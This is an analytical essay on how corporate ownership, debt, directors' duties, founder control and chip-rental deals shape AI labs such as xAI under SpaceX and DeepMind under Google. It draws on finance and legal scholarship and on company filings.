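Stewart Myers's *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977) describes a problem, now called debt overhang, that is more worrying than high interest payments. The owners of a company that already owes more than it is worth may refuse to pay for a project that is clearly worth doing.

Suppose a lab has assets worth 60, debts of 100, and a project that costs 20 and will add 30. The lab has no spare cash, so its shareholders would have to put in the 20.

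| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab's assets | 60 | 90 |
| Lenders receive | 60 | 90 |
| Shareholders receive | 0 | 0 |
| Shareholders put in | 0 | 20 |

The project creates a gain of 10, but the lenders collect all 30 and the shareholders lose their 20, so the shareholders won't fund it. If the debts were 70 or less, the shareholders would at least get their money back.

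The shareholders of such a lab do have a reason to fund long shots. Suppose another project also costs 20 but has a one-in-ten chance of adding 300 and otherwise adds nothing, so that it too adds 30 on average. If it succeeds, the lab is worth 360, the lenders take their 100 and the shareholders keep 260. A tenth of 260 is 26, which is more than the 20 they put in. So an overindebted lab might well drop steady work, including most work on safety, and still gamble on a breakthrough. That would be bad for the public-benefit aim and possibly good for the capability aim, at least until the money ran out.

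xAI does not seem to have been in this position. Its bonds traded above face value before the merger, which they would hardly have done if lenders had expected to lose money. In January, investors put in $20 billion of new equity, and shareholders under a debt overhang refuse to do exactly that. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, more than ten times its debts, though that figure came from a deal with Musk on both sides. xAI was short of cash, which is a different problem from owing more than it was worth, and SpaceX was well placed to solve it.

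Michael Jensen made a case for debt in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it on growth for its own sake. Debt forces them to pay the cash out, and the threat of default keeps them careful. The argument doesn't fit xAI, which had no spare cash, and Jensen thought debt was less important for disciplining fast-growing companies with good projects and no free cash. It better fits a rich parent such as SpaceX, which in June had $100 billion and a chief executive whom nobody could outvote, although SpaceX was also growing fast.

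Lenders' discipline may help a company but harm an unusual lab inside it. *Banks' Interventions and Firms' Innovation* (Gu, Mao and Tian, 2017) studied companies that had broken a loan covenant, which gives banks the power to intervene. The companies then produced fewer patents, though not worse ones, and their value rose. The cuts fell mainly on research unrelated to their core business. A few years ago, lenders might have seen a rocket maker's AI lab as unrelated research. But AI now accounts for most of SpaceX's capital spending, so lenders would have more trouble deciding which business is the core one.

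Debt overhang disappears when the parent is the lender. DeepMind depends on Google for its money. If a lab like that owed its parent the 100 in the example, the parent would collect the 30 as lender even if it got nothing as shareholder. The parent would gain 10 by funding the project, so it would have no financial reason to refuse. It can also extend a loan or write it off without asking anyone. But a lab that owes money only to its parent has no outside lenders to turn to if the parent loses interest, and no contract that obliges the parent to keep paying.

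### Borrowing against the chips

SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents on September 30, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). At that rate the cash would last less than eight months, not counting the company's earnings and its other investments.

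The next round of borrowing was more expensive. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that investors wanted about 7.75% on debt backed by SpaceX's chips and 8.3% on the riskiest part. The deal still went ahead and grew to about $44 billion. The investment firm Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced the notes in November to pay for Nvidia chips due for delivery in the first half of 2027, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026).

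A company managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy these chips and lease them to SpaceX under a contract signed on December 1. According to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch in advance, then a nineteenth of the remaining cost every quarter, plus interest at about 8.28%.

If all the chips arrived at once, the remaining cost would be $43.6 billion. The first quarter's rent would be $2.3 billion plus $0.9 billion of interest, or $3.2 billion. A full year's interest on the starting balance would be $3.6 billion, four times what SpaceX saved by refinancing the old debts. The chips will arrive in batches, so the payments will build up more gradually.

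SpaceX must pay the rent whether or not the chips earn money, which adds to the pressure to lease them to paying customers instead of using them to train the next Grok. A $3.2 billion payment would equal more than two-fifths of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue. If SpaceX stopped paying, the lessor could ordinarily take the chips back, a right the holders of June's unsecured bonds don't have.

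## What directors of an owned company may do for its mission

Lenders and lessors can enforce their contracts against a lab's parent company, but the lab's own directors have much less power over it. By default, American and British law require directors to run a solvent, wholly owned company for its owner's benefit. An owner who dislikes their decisions can replace them.

### The default rule

The leading American case involves Panhandle Eastern, a natural gas pipeline company that owned all of Anadarko, an oil and gas exploration company. In August 1986, Panhandle decided to distribute Anadarko's shares to its own shareholders on October 1. On September 30, Anadarko's board met to vote on new contracts between the two companies. According to Anadarko's later complaint, the contracts made Anadarko settle what Panhandle owed it for less than ten cents on the dollar. They also made Anadarko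 cover a potential liability of several billion dollars to Algeria's state oil company.

Anadarko's general counsel warned the directors that approving unfair contracts would breach their duty to the people about to become its shareholders. The board approved the contracts three to two, and all three votes in favour came from men who held posts at Panhandle or its other subsidiaries.

After becoming independent, Anadarko sued and lost. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.*, Walsh (1988) acknowledged the "obvious one-sidedness" of the contracts. But directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders", and Panhandle was still Anadarko's only owner on September 30. If Anadarko had already had outside shareholders, the three directors would have had to prove that the contracts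 were entirely fair to those shareholders.

The reasoning is that directors owe loyalty to the people whose money they manage. When a parent owns every share, a deal that hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent only moves money that already belongs to the parent. A later case, *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young, L.L.P* (Strine, 2006), involved a listed insurance group that had bought three other companies within two years. A trust sued the parent's directors on behalf of the group's American subsidiary. Law Journal Newsletters (2006) explains that the trust had to show a breach of duties owed to the subsidiary, and that Delaware law recognises no such duties.

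This logic works well for money but poorly for a public-benefit aim. Most people who would gain from a careful AI lab own no shares in it or its parent, so their losses don't appear in either company's finances.

Suppose a parent wants its lab to release a model in March, but the lab's directors think safety testing will take until May. The directors can argue that a rushed release would bring lawsuits or drive away customers, because those harms affect the parent's interests. They can refuse to break the law. They can also ask who wants the release and why, since they owe their duty to the parent and its shareholders as a whole, and one executive may have private reasons for hurrying. But if the parent's board has heard these objections and still wants the March release, the directors have no legal ground for delaying it unless the parent has signed a contract or adopted a charter term that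 gives them one.

Delaware law does not directly govern either xAI or DeepMind. xAI's holding company was a Nevada corporation and then a Nevada LLC, in which managers' duties depend largely on the governing documents, which SpaceX wrote. DeepMind's main company is British. Still, courts in other states often look to Delaware law, and the argument about pockets applies just as well in Nevada. By the same argument, three of the AI unit's companies could guarantee all of SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan, because helping the parent borrow is a proper use of a solvent subsidiary's assets.

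### When the subsidiary cannot pay its debts

Once a subsidiary is insolvent, further losses fall on its lenders. A Delaware bankruptcy judge held in 2006 that directors of an insolvent subsidiary owe duties to the subsidiary itself and to its creditors (*In re Scott Acquisition Corp.*, described in Salazar 2006, *Trenwick America*).

Soon afterwards, in the insurance case, Strine rejected claims for "deepening insolvency", in which plaintiffs blame directors for keeping a failing company going while its debts grow. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2007, relying on his opinion instead of writing its own, according to Perkins Coie's *Delaware Courts Reject Deepening Insolvency Cause of Action*.

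Directors' duties in a company that is troubled but not yet insolvent took longer to settle. *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young LLP* (Morris James, 2006) recounts that Delaware's courts had struggled for fifteen years with what directors of such companies owe to creditors. Pileggi still found no clear guidance for troubled companies with a single owner in *Duties of Directors of Wholly-Owned, Financially Troubled Subsidiaries* (2011).

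A lab that loses billions of dollars a year could plausibly end up in this position, though xAI does not seem to have been in it when SpaceX bought it. The exception would help the lab's mission only by accident, by making it risky for a parent to take chips or models out of an insolvent lab without paying for them. But creditors want their money back, and if selling the computers would repay more of the debt than training another model, the directors could not refuse to sell merely because the lab exists to build AGI. The rejection of deepening-insolvency claims does give directors some protection, since they aren't liable for gambling in good faith on one more training run just because it fails.

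### DeepMind's British company

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 sets the equivalent duty for directors of DeepMind's British company. They must act in the way they honestly think most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole". A company's members are its shareholders, and DeepMind's only shareholder is part of the Google group.

The section also requires directors to consider other factors, including the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, the effect on the community and the environment, and the company's reputation for high standards. A DeepMind director who wanted more safety testing could cite several of these, which is more than the Delaware rule offers. But directors consider them while serving the shareholder, and neither employees nor the community can sue if directors ignore them. The company can sue,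 as can a shareholder on its behalf, but Google controls both.

Subsection (2) is more promising. To the extent that a company has purposes other than benefiting its members, its directors must work to achieve those purposes instead. DeepMind's constitution could in principle say that the company exists to develop AGI safely for humanity. Its directors would then have a duty to pursue that aim, even where doing so cost Google money.

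Such a clause is difficult to keep in place. Shareholders with 75% of the votes can normally change a company's constitution. A company can entrench a clause by setting stricter conditions for changing it, but under section 22 of the Act, entrenchment never prevents a change that all the shareholders agree to. If Google is the only shareholder, it can therefore delete even an entrenched clause. If a charity held even one share, Google could no longer do so alone.

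Such a clause would also cover only part of the lab. The former Google Brain developed inside Google in California, and Google could move sensitive work to a company without the clause.

### Would public-benefit status help?

In the United States, a company with a purpose besides profit can incorporate as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic did so, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned a PBC controlled by its nonprofit's board. The form does much less to protect the mission of a lab owned by a larger company.

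Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. In the example of the March release, directors who hold the model back until May are therefore doing their job. The parent would have trouble suing them for disloyalty, because courts accept an informed and disinterested decision if a person of sound judgement could approve it. The same standard would protect directors who released the model in March.

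The parent can still dismiss the directors, and the public can't force them to withhold the model. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, anyone suing over how the directors balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit must own at least 2% of the PBC's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Being an intended beneficiary gives no right to sue. In a wholly owned PBC, the only shareholder who can sue is the parent, which is also the party most likely to have pressed the directors to neglect the public benefit.

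Shareholders of the parent own no shares in the subsidiary, so they do not meet the test on their own. But Delaware allows "double derivative" suits, in which a parent's shareholder acts on the parent's behalf to enforce the subsidiary's rights. It is uncertain whether such a plaintiff could count the parent's shares in the subsidiary towards the 2%, and the parent's own limits on lawsuits might block the case first.

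Nevada's benefit corporation law, unlike Delaware's, follows a model act that many states have adopted with changes. Under the model act, the company, its directors, and shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue over a neglected public benefit. Anyone who owns 5% of the company's parent can also sue, which is an advantage over Delaware law for an owned lab. But the remedy is weak, because the company doesn't have to pay damages for failing to create a public benefit. An actual case would depend on the wording of Nevada's own statute.

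The right would have been of limited use at SpaceX. At the flotation price, 5% of the company was worth nearly $90 billion. Musk was the only person listed in the prospectus as holding that much of the company as a whole, so other shareholders would have had to combine their holdings to reach 5%.

PBC status has more effect when someone outside the group holds shares. If a foundation had owned 2% of xAI at the merger price, its stake would have been worth $5 billion and it could have sued under Delaware's rules. But a sole owner can easily drop the status. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC has needed only an ordinary majority vote to become a normal company, so a parent with all the shares can approve the change by signing a form.

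### How xAI gave up its benefit status

xAI itself was a Nevada benefit corporation for little more than a year. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. That is close to the standard wording of the model act, and it mentions neither AI nor safety. A court would have found it hard to say which decisions about Grok went against it.

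The Decoder also reported that an outsider had to assess xAI's impact every year and that xAI had to publish a report. Under the model act, the outsider only writes the standard, and the company assesses itself against that standard. xAI seems never to have published such a report.

xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation on May 9, 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change drew so little notice that Fortune still listed xAI as a benefit corporation a year later. Musk's own lawyers made the same mistake that month in a filing in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

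xAI lost its benefit status almost 21 months before SpaceX bought it, so corporate ownership can't have caused the loss. At the time, xAI was an independent company under its founder and had not yet merged with X. The loss is evidence that xAI's commitment to a public benefit was already weak in law, though we can infer little from it about how carefully the lab worked.

If xAI had kept its benefit status, the merger would have been somewhat harder to approve. The model act requires two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares for a merger that ends a company's benefit status, whereas SpaceX's purchase needed only majorities. Investors who cared about the benefit would have had a chance to bargain over it. But most of them were about to exchange their shares for SpaceX stock, so they may well have voted yes anyway.

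### Who controls the parent

If a lab's directors must serve the parent, the lab's mission depends on who controls the parent's board. SpaceX and Alphabet have dual-class shares, which give their founders far more votes than their share of the equity would.

SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Musk holds 91.6% of Class B. SpaceX (2026) announced in June that the banks running the flotation had bought all the extra shares on offer. This left Musk with 82.3% of the votes and about 46% of the shares. About a fifth of all votes come from restricted shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned.

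Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three. Musk has a majority in both votes. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

Musk could keep most of this power with a much smaller stake. Class B shares generally become Class A when sold, and other people hold only about 477 million Class B shares. If he sold all his shares except 480 million Class B shares, he would still hold a majority of that class and could choose five of SpaceX's eight directors while owning less than 4% of the company.

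The board that SpaceX named for its flotation had several members with other interests in AI:

| Director | Elected by | Outside ties |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | Chief executive of Tesla |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | None in AI; she is SpaceX's president |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | Founder of Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI |
| Donald Harrison | Class B | Senior executive at Google |
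| Luke Nosek | Class B | Venture investor, on DeepMind's board before Google bought it |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shares | Director of Tesla |
| Randy Glein | All shares | Venture investor |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shares | Venture investor, former director of Tesla |

SpaceX's board counts Nosek, Ehrenpreis, Glein, Jurvetson and Harrison as "independent" under Nasdaq's rules. Well-informed outsiders would probably expect this for all of them except Harrison, who works for a competitor of Grok. The rules test a director's ties to SpaceX, so a director can qualify while working for the owner of a rival lab.

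SpaceX is also a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one where a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or an independent committee to set pay and nominate directors. SpaceX has used the committee exemption to put Gracias on its pay and nominating committee.

xAI's subsidiaries have committed to pay Valor $20.2 billion in total under three leases. A director whose firm earns rent on the lab's chips has a reason to favour spending on AI, which might help the capability aim. But he also has a reason to prefer leasing from Valor over a cheaper source. Under a policy adopted for the flotation, the audit committee reviews such deals, and directors with a stake in a deal cannot take part.

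Musk has more freedom than that. SpaceX's charter allows him to own businesses that compete with it, and he has no duty to offer SpaceX opportunities he finds elsewhere. If he thought of a better route to AGI, he could pursue it at Tesla or in a new company. SpaceX and Tesla are already working together on Macrohard, a project to build a software company run entirely by AI, and at the time of the flotation they had not settled who would own the intellectual property. The lab could therefore lose its most important project without SpaceX's board voting to give it up.

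SpaceX's prospectus gives little basis for challenging such a decision. The closest it comes to a public-benefit aim is the goal of making AI "a force for human flourishing and a benefit to civilization". It contrasts this with the danger of "terrestrial resource depletion and instability", so the passage is mainly an argument for moving data centres into space. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and a mission statement in a prospectus does not give its directors a separate duty to pursue the mission.

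Public shareholders can hardly raise the subject. To submit a proposal on how SpaceX tests Grok, for example, they must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months, about the same stake they would need to sue on the company's behalf. They must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Those holders would have to include Musk, because everyone else combined has less than 18%.

### What founder control does for a mission

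The case for this arrangement is that AGI takes years of spending with uncertain returns, and ordinary shareholders may not wait. SpaceX warns investors that it may put money into long-term projects even when other uses have "more short-term upside". Texas law presumes that directors who make such choices act in good faith and in the company's interests, and Musk's votes protect them from shareholders who want quicker returns. Directors are therefore very free to spend the money on AI, though none of this requires them to.

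Alphabet has a similar structure, though its founders' majority is much smaller. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of its ten-vote shares, which in recent years have given them slightly more than half of the votes between them. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board. Outside investors have therefore been unable to force Alphabet to sell or shrink DeepMind if both founders opposed it. Neither founder has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed. They could also do so if the founders gave away or sold a few large blocks of shares.

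The same votes make a lab's mission depend on one or two people's continued interest. SpaceX's prospectus describes the company as "highly dependent" on Musk, who also runs Tesla and does not work for SpaceX full time. xAI's history suggests that such control protects the capability aim better than the public-benefit aim. Under Musk, the lab got an enormous amount of computing power but gave up the only legal status that obliged its directors to consider the public.

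If Musk died, control of SpaceX could pass to his heirs rather than to other shareholders, because Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they go to family members or certain trusts. The heirs could then choose most of SpaceX's board, and through it the lab's leaders, even if they had no particular interest in AGI.

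## How the parent shares out money and computing power

Musk's voting power leaves SpaceX free to spend heavily on AI, but headquarters still has to decide how to divide money between Grok and the rocket and satellite businesses. Economists call this an internal capital market, because headquarters allocates money within the group as banks and investors do among separate companies. Chips are now so scarce that AI companies ration computing power in much the same way.

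### Picking winners or keeping the peace

In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), the economist Jeremy Stein explained how a company's headquarters can allocate money better than a bank can. Both can refuse to fund a project, but headquarters can also take cash from one division and give it to another, which Stein called "winner-picking".

Suppose a group has 100 to invest. Its satellite business could turn 50 into 55. Its AI lab could turn a first 50 into 75 and a second 50 into 65. As separate companies with 50 each, the two would end up with 130. If headquarters gives the lab all 100, the group ends up with 140 without raising new money.

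Stein thought this might work best when headquarters oversees a few similar businesses. An executive who overrates all satellites equally will still pick the best one, but may wrongly favor a satellite over a language model. SpaceX therefore has a harder job than a company that makes only one kind of product.

Three years later, Stein and David Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) described how this process goes wrong. In their model, managers can spend time running their divisions or making themselves harder to replace. The manager of a weak division gives up little by neglecting it, so he has more reason to work on his own bargaining position. The chief executive has to buy him off, and prefers to do so with a bigger investment budget rather than cash, because outside investors bear more of the cost. As a result, strong divisions subsidise weak ones, and headquarters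 spreads money too evenly.

In both theories, a good investment is one that earns a high return for the owners, which isn't the same as progress towards AGI. If renting out chips earns more than training a model on them, a headquarters that is good at picking winners will rent out the chips. A lab with a long-term mission might do better under a boss who favours it even when other divisions would earn more.

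Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) points to another risk for a lab funded by a sister company. When the price of oil collapsed in 1986, oil companies also cut investment in their businesses outside oil, mainly in those that the rest of the company had been subsidising. The fall in the oil price had not made those businesses any less promising. A lab that depends on Starlink or on search advertising could likewise have its funding cut after a bad year that has nothing to do with AI.

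### What conglomerates did to research

The most relevant evidence on research comes from Amit Seru's *Firm Boundaries Matter* (2014), which tests whether companies invent less after a conglomerate buys them. Simply comparing companies before and after a purchase would be misleading, because owners may sell when their company is running out of ideas and would file fewer patents even without the sale.

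Seru therefore compared takeover targets acquired by a company in a different line of business with targets whose announced mergers failed for reasons unrelated to their research. Both groups had attracted a buyer, so they should have been fairly similar beforehand. The effect of the merger is the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

He measured novelty by how often later patents cited a company's patents, compared with other patents of the same age in the same technology. A patent with 12 citations scores 1.5 if comparable patents average 8. Suppose the average score falls from 1.2 to 0.8 at companies that were bought, and from 1.2 to 1.1 at companies whose deals failed. The merger would then account for 0.3 of the 0.4 drop, because the other 0.1 would have happened anyway.

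The companies that conglomerates bought later produced fewer and less novel patents than the failed targets. Most of the decline came from inventors who stayed and became less productive, not from those who left. The decline was larger where the buyer moved money among its divisions more actively. This suggests that the flexibility Stein admired has a drawback, because when headquarters can take back a budget at any time, researchers have good reason to choose projects with quick results that are easy to explain.

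The buyers still pursued new ideas by moving some research into alliances and joint ventures outside the company. Conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control their own research budgets. This is only a correlation, and companies with good researchers may simply trust them more.

Patents are a poor measure of frontier AI. Labs keep many of their training methods secret and publish others freely, and a new model can be a great advance without producing an important patent. Citations also take years to build up, so nobody could yet apply Seru's measure to xAI. His comparison also assumes that a target whose deal fails carries on much as before, but xAI would have had far less money for chips without SpaceX. Few companies in older industries needed nearly as much equipment to do research.

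The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether Grok will get bigger or more capable, which depends heavily on computing power. It is better evidence about whether the lab will try unusual ideas, since the incentive to play safe doesn't depend on the industry. DeepMind is a partial counterexample. Several years after Google bought it, it built AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won its leaders a Nobel Prize. But Google gave DeepMind unusual freedom in those years, which fits Seru's result on research budgets.

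### Where SpaceX's money went

SpaceX has spread its money unevenly. The table shows its capital expenditure in billions of dollars, next to the operating income of the Connectivity segment, which is mostly Starlink. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from SpaceX's prospectus (*S-1/A*), and the second-quarter figures come from its August results. The third-quarter AI figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

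| Period | AI | Rockets and Starlink | AI's share | Connectivity operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 61% | 4.4 |
| First quarter 2026 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 76% | 1.2 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 86% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.4 | 3.1 | 84% | 2.4 |

The biggest single commitment is not counted in capital expenditure. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is more than the AI segment's $52.7 billion of capital expenditure over the whole period in the table. SpaceX paid in its own stock, so the purchase used little cash but diluted every shareholder, including those who had invested for its rocket business.

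The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* noted that Starlink was the only profitable segment in the second quarter. AI's capital spending that quarter was nine times the operating income of Connectivity, the Starlink segment, so most of the money had to come from investors and lenders. Starlink's profits helped persuade them to provide it.

AI's growth has not yet reduced capital spending on the other businesses. Connectivity's capital spending rose from an average of about $1 billion a quarter in 2025 to $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business. The Space segment's spending also rose, to $1.2 billion. Gerut reported that analysts expect Connectivity to spend $22.8 billion in 2028, more than five times its 2025 total. They also expect the whole company's capital spending to nearly triple between 2026 and 2028, to $197.4 billion.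 If investors become less willing to fund this spending, headquarters will face the harder choices that the theories describe.

The pattern looks more like winner-picking than politics. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a weak division, meaning one with poor prospects, gets somewhat more than it deserves, whereas SpaceX gave more than four-fifths of its capital spending to one segment. That segment had the largest losses, but a division can lose money now and still have the best prospects.

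Politics in their sense also depends on a chief executive whom division managers can pressure. Musk founded the lab and nobody can dismiss him, so he hardly needed lobbying to fund it. A more likely mistake at SpaceX is that he overrates his own project. Outsiders would be unable to distinguish that from picking a winner until the results came in.

SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. The whole AI segment, at its third-quarter revenue rate of about $30 billion a year, would need about 21 months to take in the $52.7 billion it has spent since the start of 2025, before paying for electricity or staff. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SpaceX, because its claim covers only new projects and some of the chips it has paid for weren't running yet. Still, the segment as a whole is not recovering its spending that quickly.

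SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, its first as a public company. Connectivity contributed $2.37 billion, which leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together. If this continued for a year, the AI segment would have a much stronger position within the company than it had in 2025, when it lost $6.4 billion. But the improvement came mainly from a business that was not part of xAI's founding mission.

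### Renting chips to competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, and in June it made a similar deal with Google. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the number of Nvidia chips in each deal, so we can calculate a price per chip.

| Customer | Chips | Full monthly fee | Fee per chip per month | Runs until |
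|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | $3,846 | May 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | $8,364 | June 2029 |

Google's price works out to $8,364 per chip per month ($920 million ÷ 110,000), or about $11.50 an hour. That somewhat overstates the price of the chip alone, because the filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) lists processors, memory and "other related components" as part of the same capacity.

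Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, most likely because it gets newer and faster chips, though the market was also moving in SpaceX's favour. Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, said in August that the economics were improving with each agreement the company signed. Google also wanted the capacity by a fixed date. It could have cancelled if SpaceX had failed to deliver by September 30, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported.

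At the full fees, the two customers together pay $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Over the full terms, the fees come to about $74 billion, not counting the cheaper months at the start. That total is far from certain because the Anthropic agreements "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days’ notice", according to the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the same term in Google's contract.

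SiliconANGLE puts the contracted sales from cloud agreements signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion, less than a fifth of the headline total. The gap probably exists because accounting rules count only what customers have firmly committed to pay.

The income also depends on very few customers. One unnamed buyer, which The Next Web took to be Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. That is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the $1.6 billion that the new cloud agreements brought in.

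SpaceX has since added cloud customers, including the AI developer Reflection AI. In July it signed up another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue over six months, starting in October. It has also reportedly discussed supplying the Pentagon.

### What it costs to train Grok

SpaceX can't rent out a chip while using it to train Grok. The lost rent is an opportunity cost, which is a real cost even though no one bills SpaceX for it. SpaceX has to buy, house and power the chip in either case, so using it for Grok costs the company nearly the full rent.

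Take a training run that uses 100,000 chips for three months:

- At Google's price: 100,000 × 3 × $8,364 = $2.5 billion
- At Anthropic's price: 100,000 × 3 × $3,846 = $1.2 billion

Before the rentals, an executive could treat chips that SpaceX had already bought as nearly free for research. Now an experiment of uncertain value has to compete with a known monthly payment for those chips. The inventors in Seru's study had a similar reason to avoid risky projects. Safety testing is at an even greater disadvantage, because it uses the same chips and its main benefit is harm that doesn't happen. The rentals could therefore weaken the public-benefit aim even if the capability aim does well.

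SpaceX could lose rental income if the market for chips weakens. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that customers could use the 90-day clause to leave for cheaper capacity. Grok's researchers would then have plenty of spare chips, but SpaceX would have lost the income that was paying for the next ones and would still owe rent on the chips it leases itself.

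In August, an analyst asked Musk how much of the new capacity SpaceX would keep for Grok. Musk expected "maybe 10%" to go to training Grok and said that share would fall over time. The rest would run finished models or go to outside customers.

A tenth of SpaceX's computing capacity could still support frontier development, because the total is growing very fast. SpaceX had 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 and 1.4 gigawatts a year later. Musk expects the total at the end of 2027 to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5, which means at least 7.5. A tenth of 7.5 gigawatts would be 0.75, nearly twice the capacity that xAI had for all purposes in mid-2025. If the expansion falls well short, as Musk's schedules often do, a tenth could be too little to keep up with rivals. A promised minimum number of chips would protect the lab better than a percentage, but SpaceX has not announced one.

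### Does the rent help the lab?

The fees from Anthropic and Google help the lab if SpaceX uses them to buy chips it would not otherwise have had, and then lets Grok's researchers use enough of those chips. At full price, the fees come to $6.5 billion a quarter, or about 40% of the AI segment's capital spending in the third quarter. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the deals give the segment a way to make money that doesn't depend on Grok. With that income, a lab can survive a weak model or two even if its own product earns little.

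If Musk decides that Grok needs all 325,000 chips that Anthropic rents, the 90-day clause also lets SpaceX take them back in three months. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year, so he would need a strong reason to do it, and the decision becomes harder as the company comes to rely on the rent.

The case against renting out chips is that SpaceX may gradually become a supplier of computing power to Grok's competitors. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters story published by KSL, described the AI unit as closer to a cloud provider than an AI lab. Anthropic and Google can use the rented chips to improve Claude and Gemini or to serve more users, and either makes it harder for Grok to win customers. Headquarters would also start to judge the AI unit by how reliably it serves the companies renting its chips. A company could become very good at building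 data centres this way and have no particular need for its own frontier lab.

SpaceX's ownership only partly explains the rentals. SpaceX paid for so much capacity that renting it out became a large business, but an independent xAI, still paying its old debts, would have been under even more pressure to rent out its chips. Other companies are considering rentals too, including Meta, which also trains its own models and was reportedly in talks in July to lease computing power to Anthropic.

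So far the spending has not made Grok the leading model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Grok 4.5 scored 64.7% against 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to figures that the investor Tunguz collected in August. The gap was smaller on general reasoning. In October Reuters described SpaceX's own AI software as overshadowed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

It is too early to judge SpaceX as an owner from these comparisons, because Grok 4.5 came out in July, only five months after the merger. Most of the chips that SpaceX paid for in 2026 could have contributed little or nothing to it. Grok 5, which Musk promised by the end of the year, is a better test. SpaceX plans to train it on all the data the company has produced in almost 25 years, which Musk thinks will make it "by far the best engineer". No outside investor could have given xAI that data. Using it may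 also lead the lab to focus on the problems SpaceX most wants solved, which would be a problem for the pursuit of AGI if the model became good at rocketry but little else.

### How Google divides its chips

Google has the same problem, with more groups competing for chips. Google DeepMind wants them to train Gemini and do research, Cloud customers want to rent them, and Search and Google's other products need them to answer users. Alphabet said in 2026 that it expected just over half of its machine-learning computing power that year to go to the Cloud business. DeepMind shares the rest with Search, YouTube, advertising and everything else, and Alphabet doesn't publish the split.

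Part of Cloud's half helps DeepMind indirectly, because many Cloud customers pay to use Gemini. Other customers use the chips to compete with DeepMind. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, so Google too rents computing power to a rival. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, and in 2026 it was short enough of computing power to pay $8,364 a month for each one. A DeepMind researcher who wants more chips is competing with customers who would pay roughly that price, adjusted for the type of chip.

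DeepMind has an advantage over Grok's developers because its parent, Alphabet, could fund it mainly from its own earnings. Alphabet's operating profit was well over $100 billion in 2025, more than its capital spending of about $91 billion. SpaceX, the parent of Grok's developers, had to raise most of its money from outsiders, who may change their minds.

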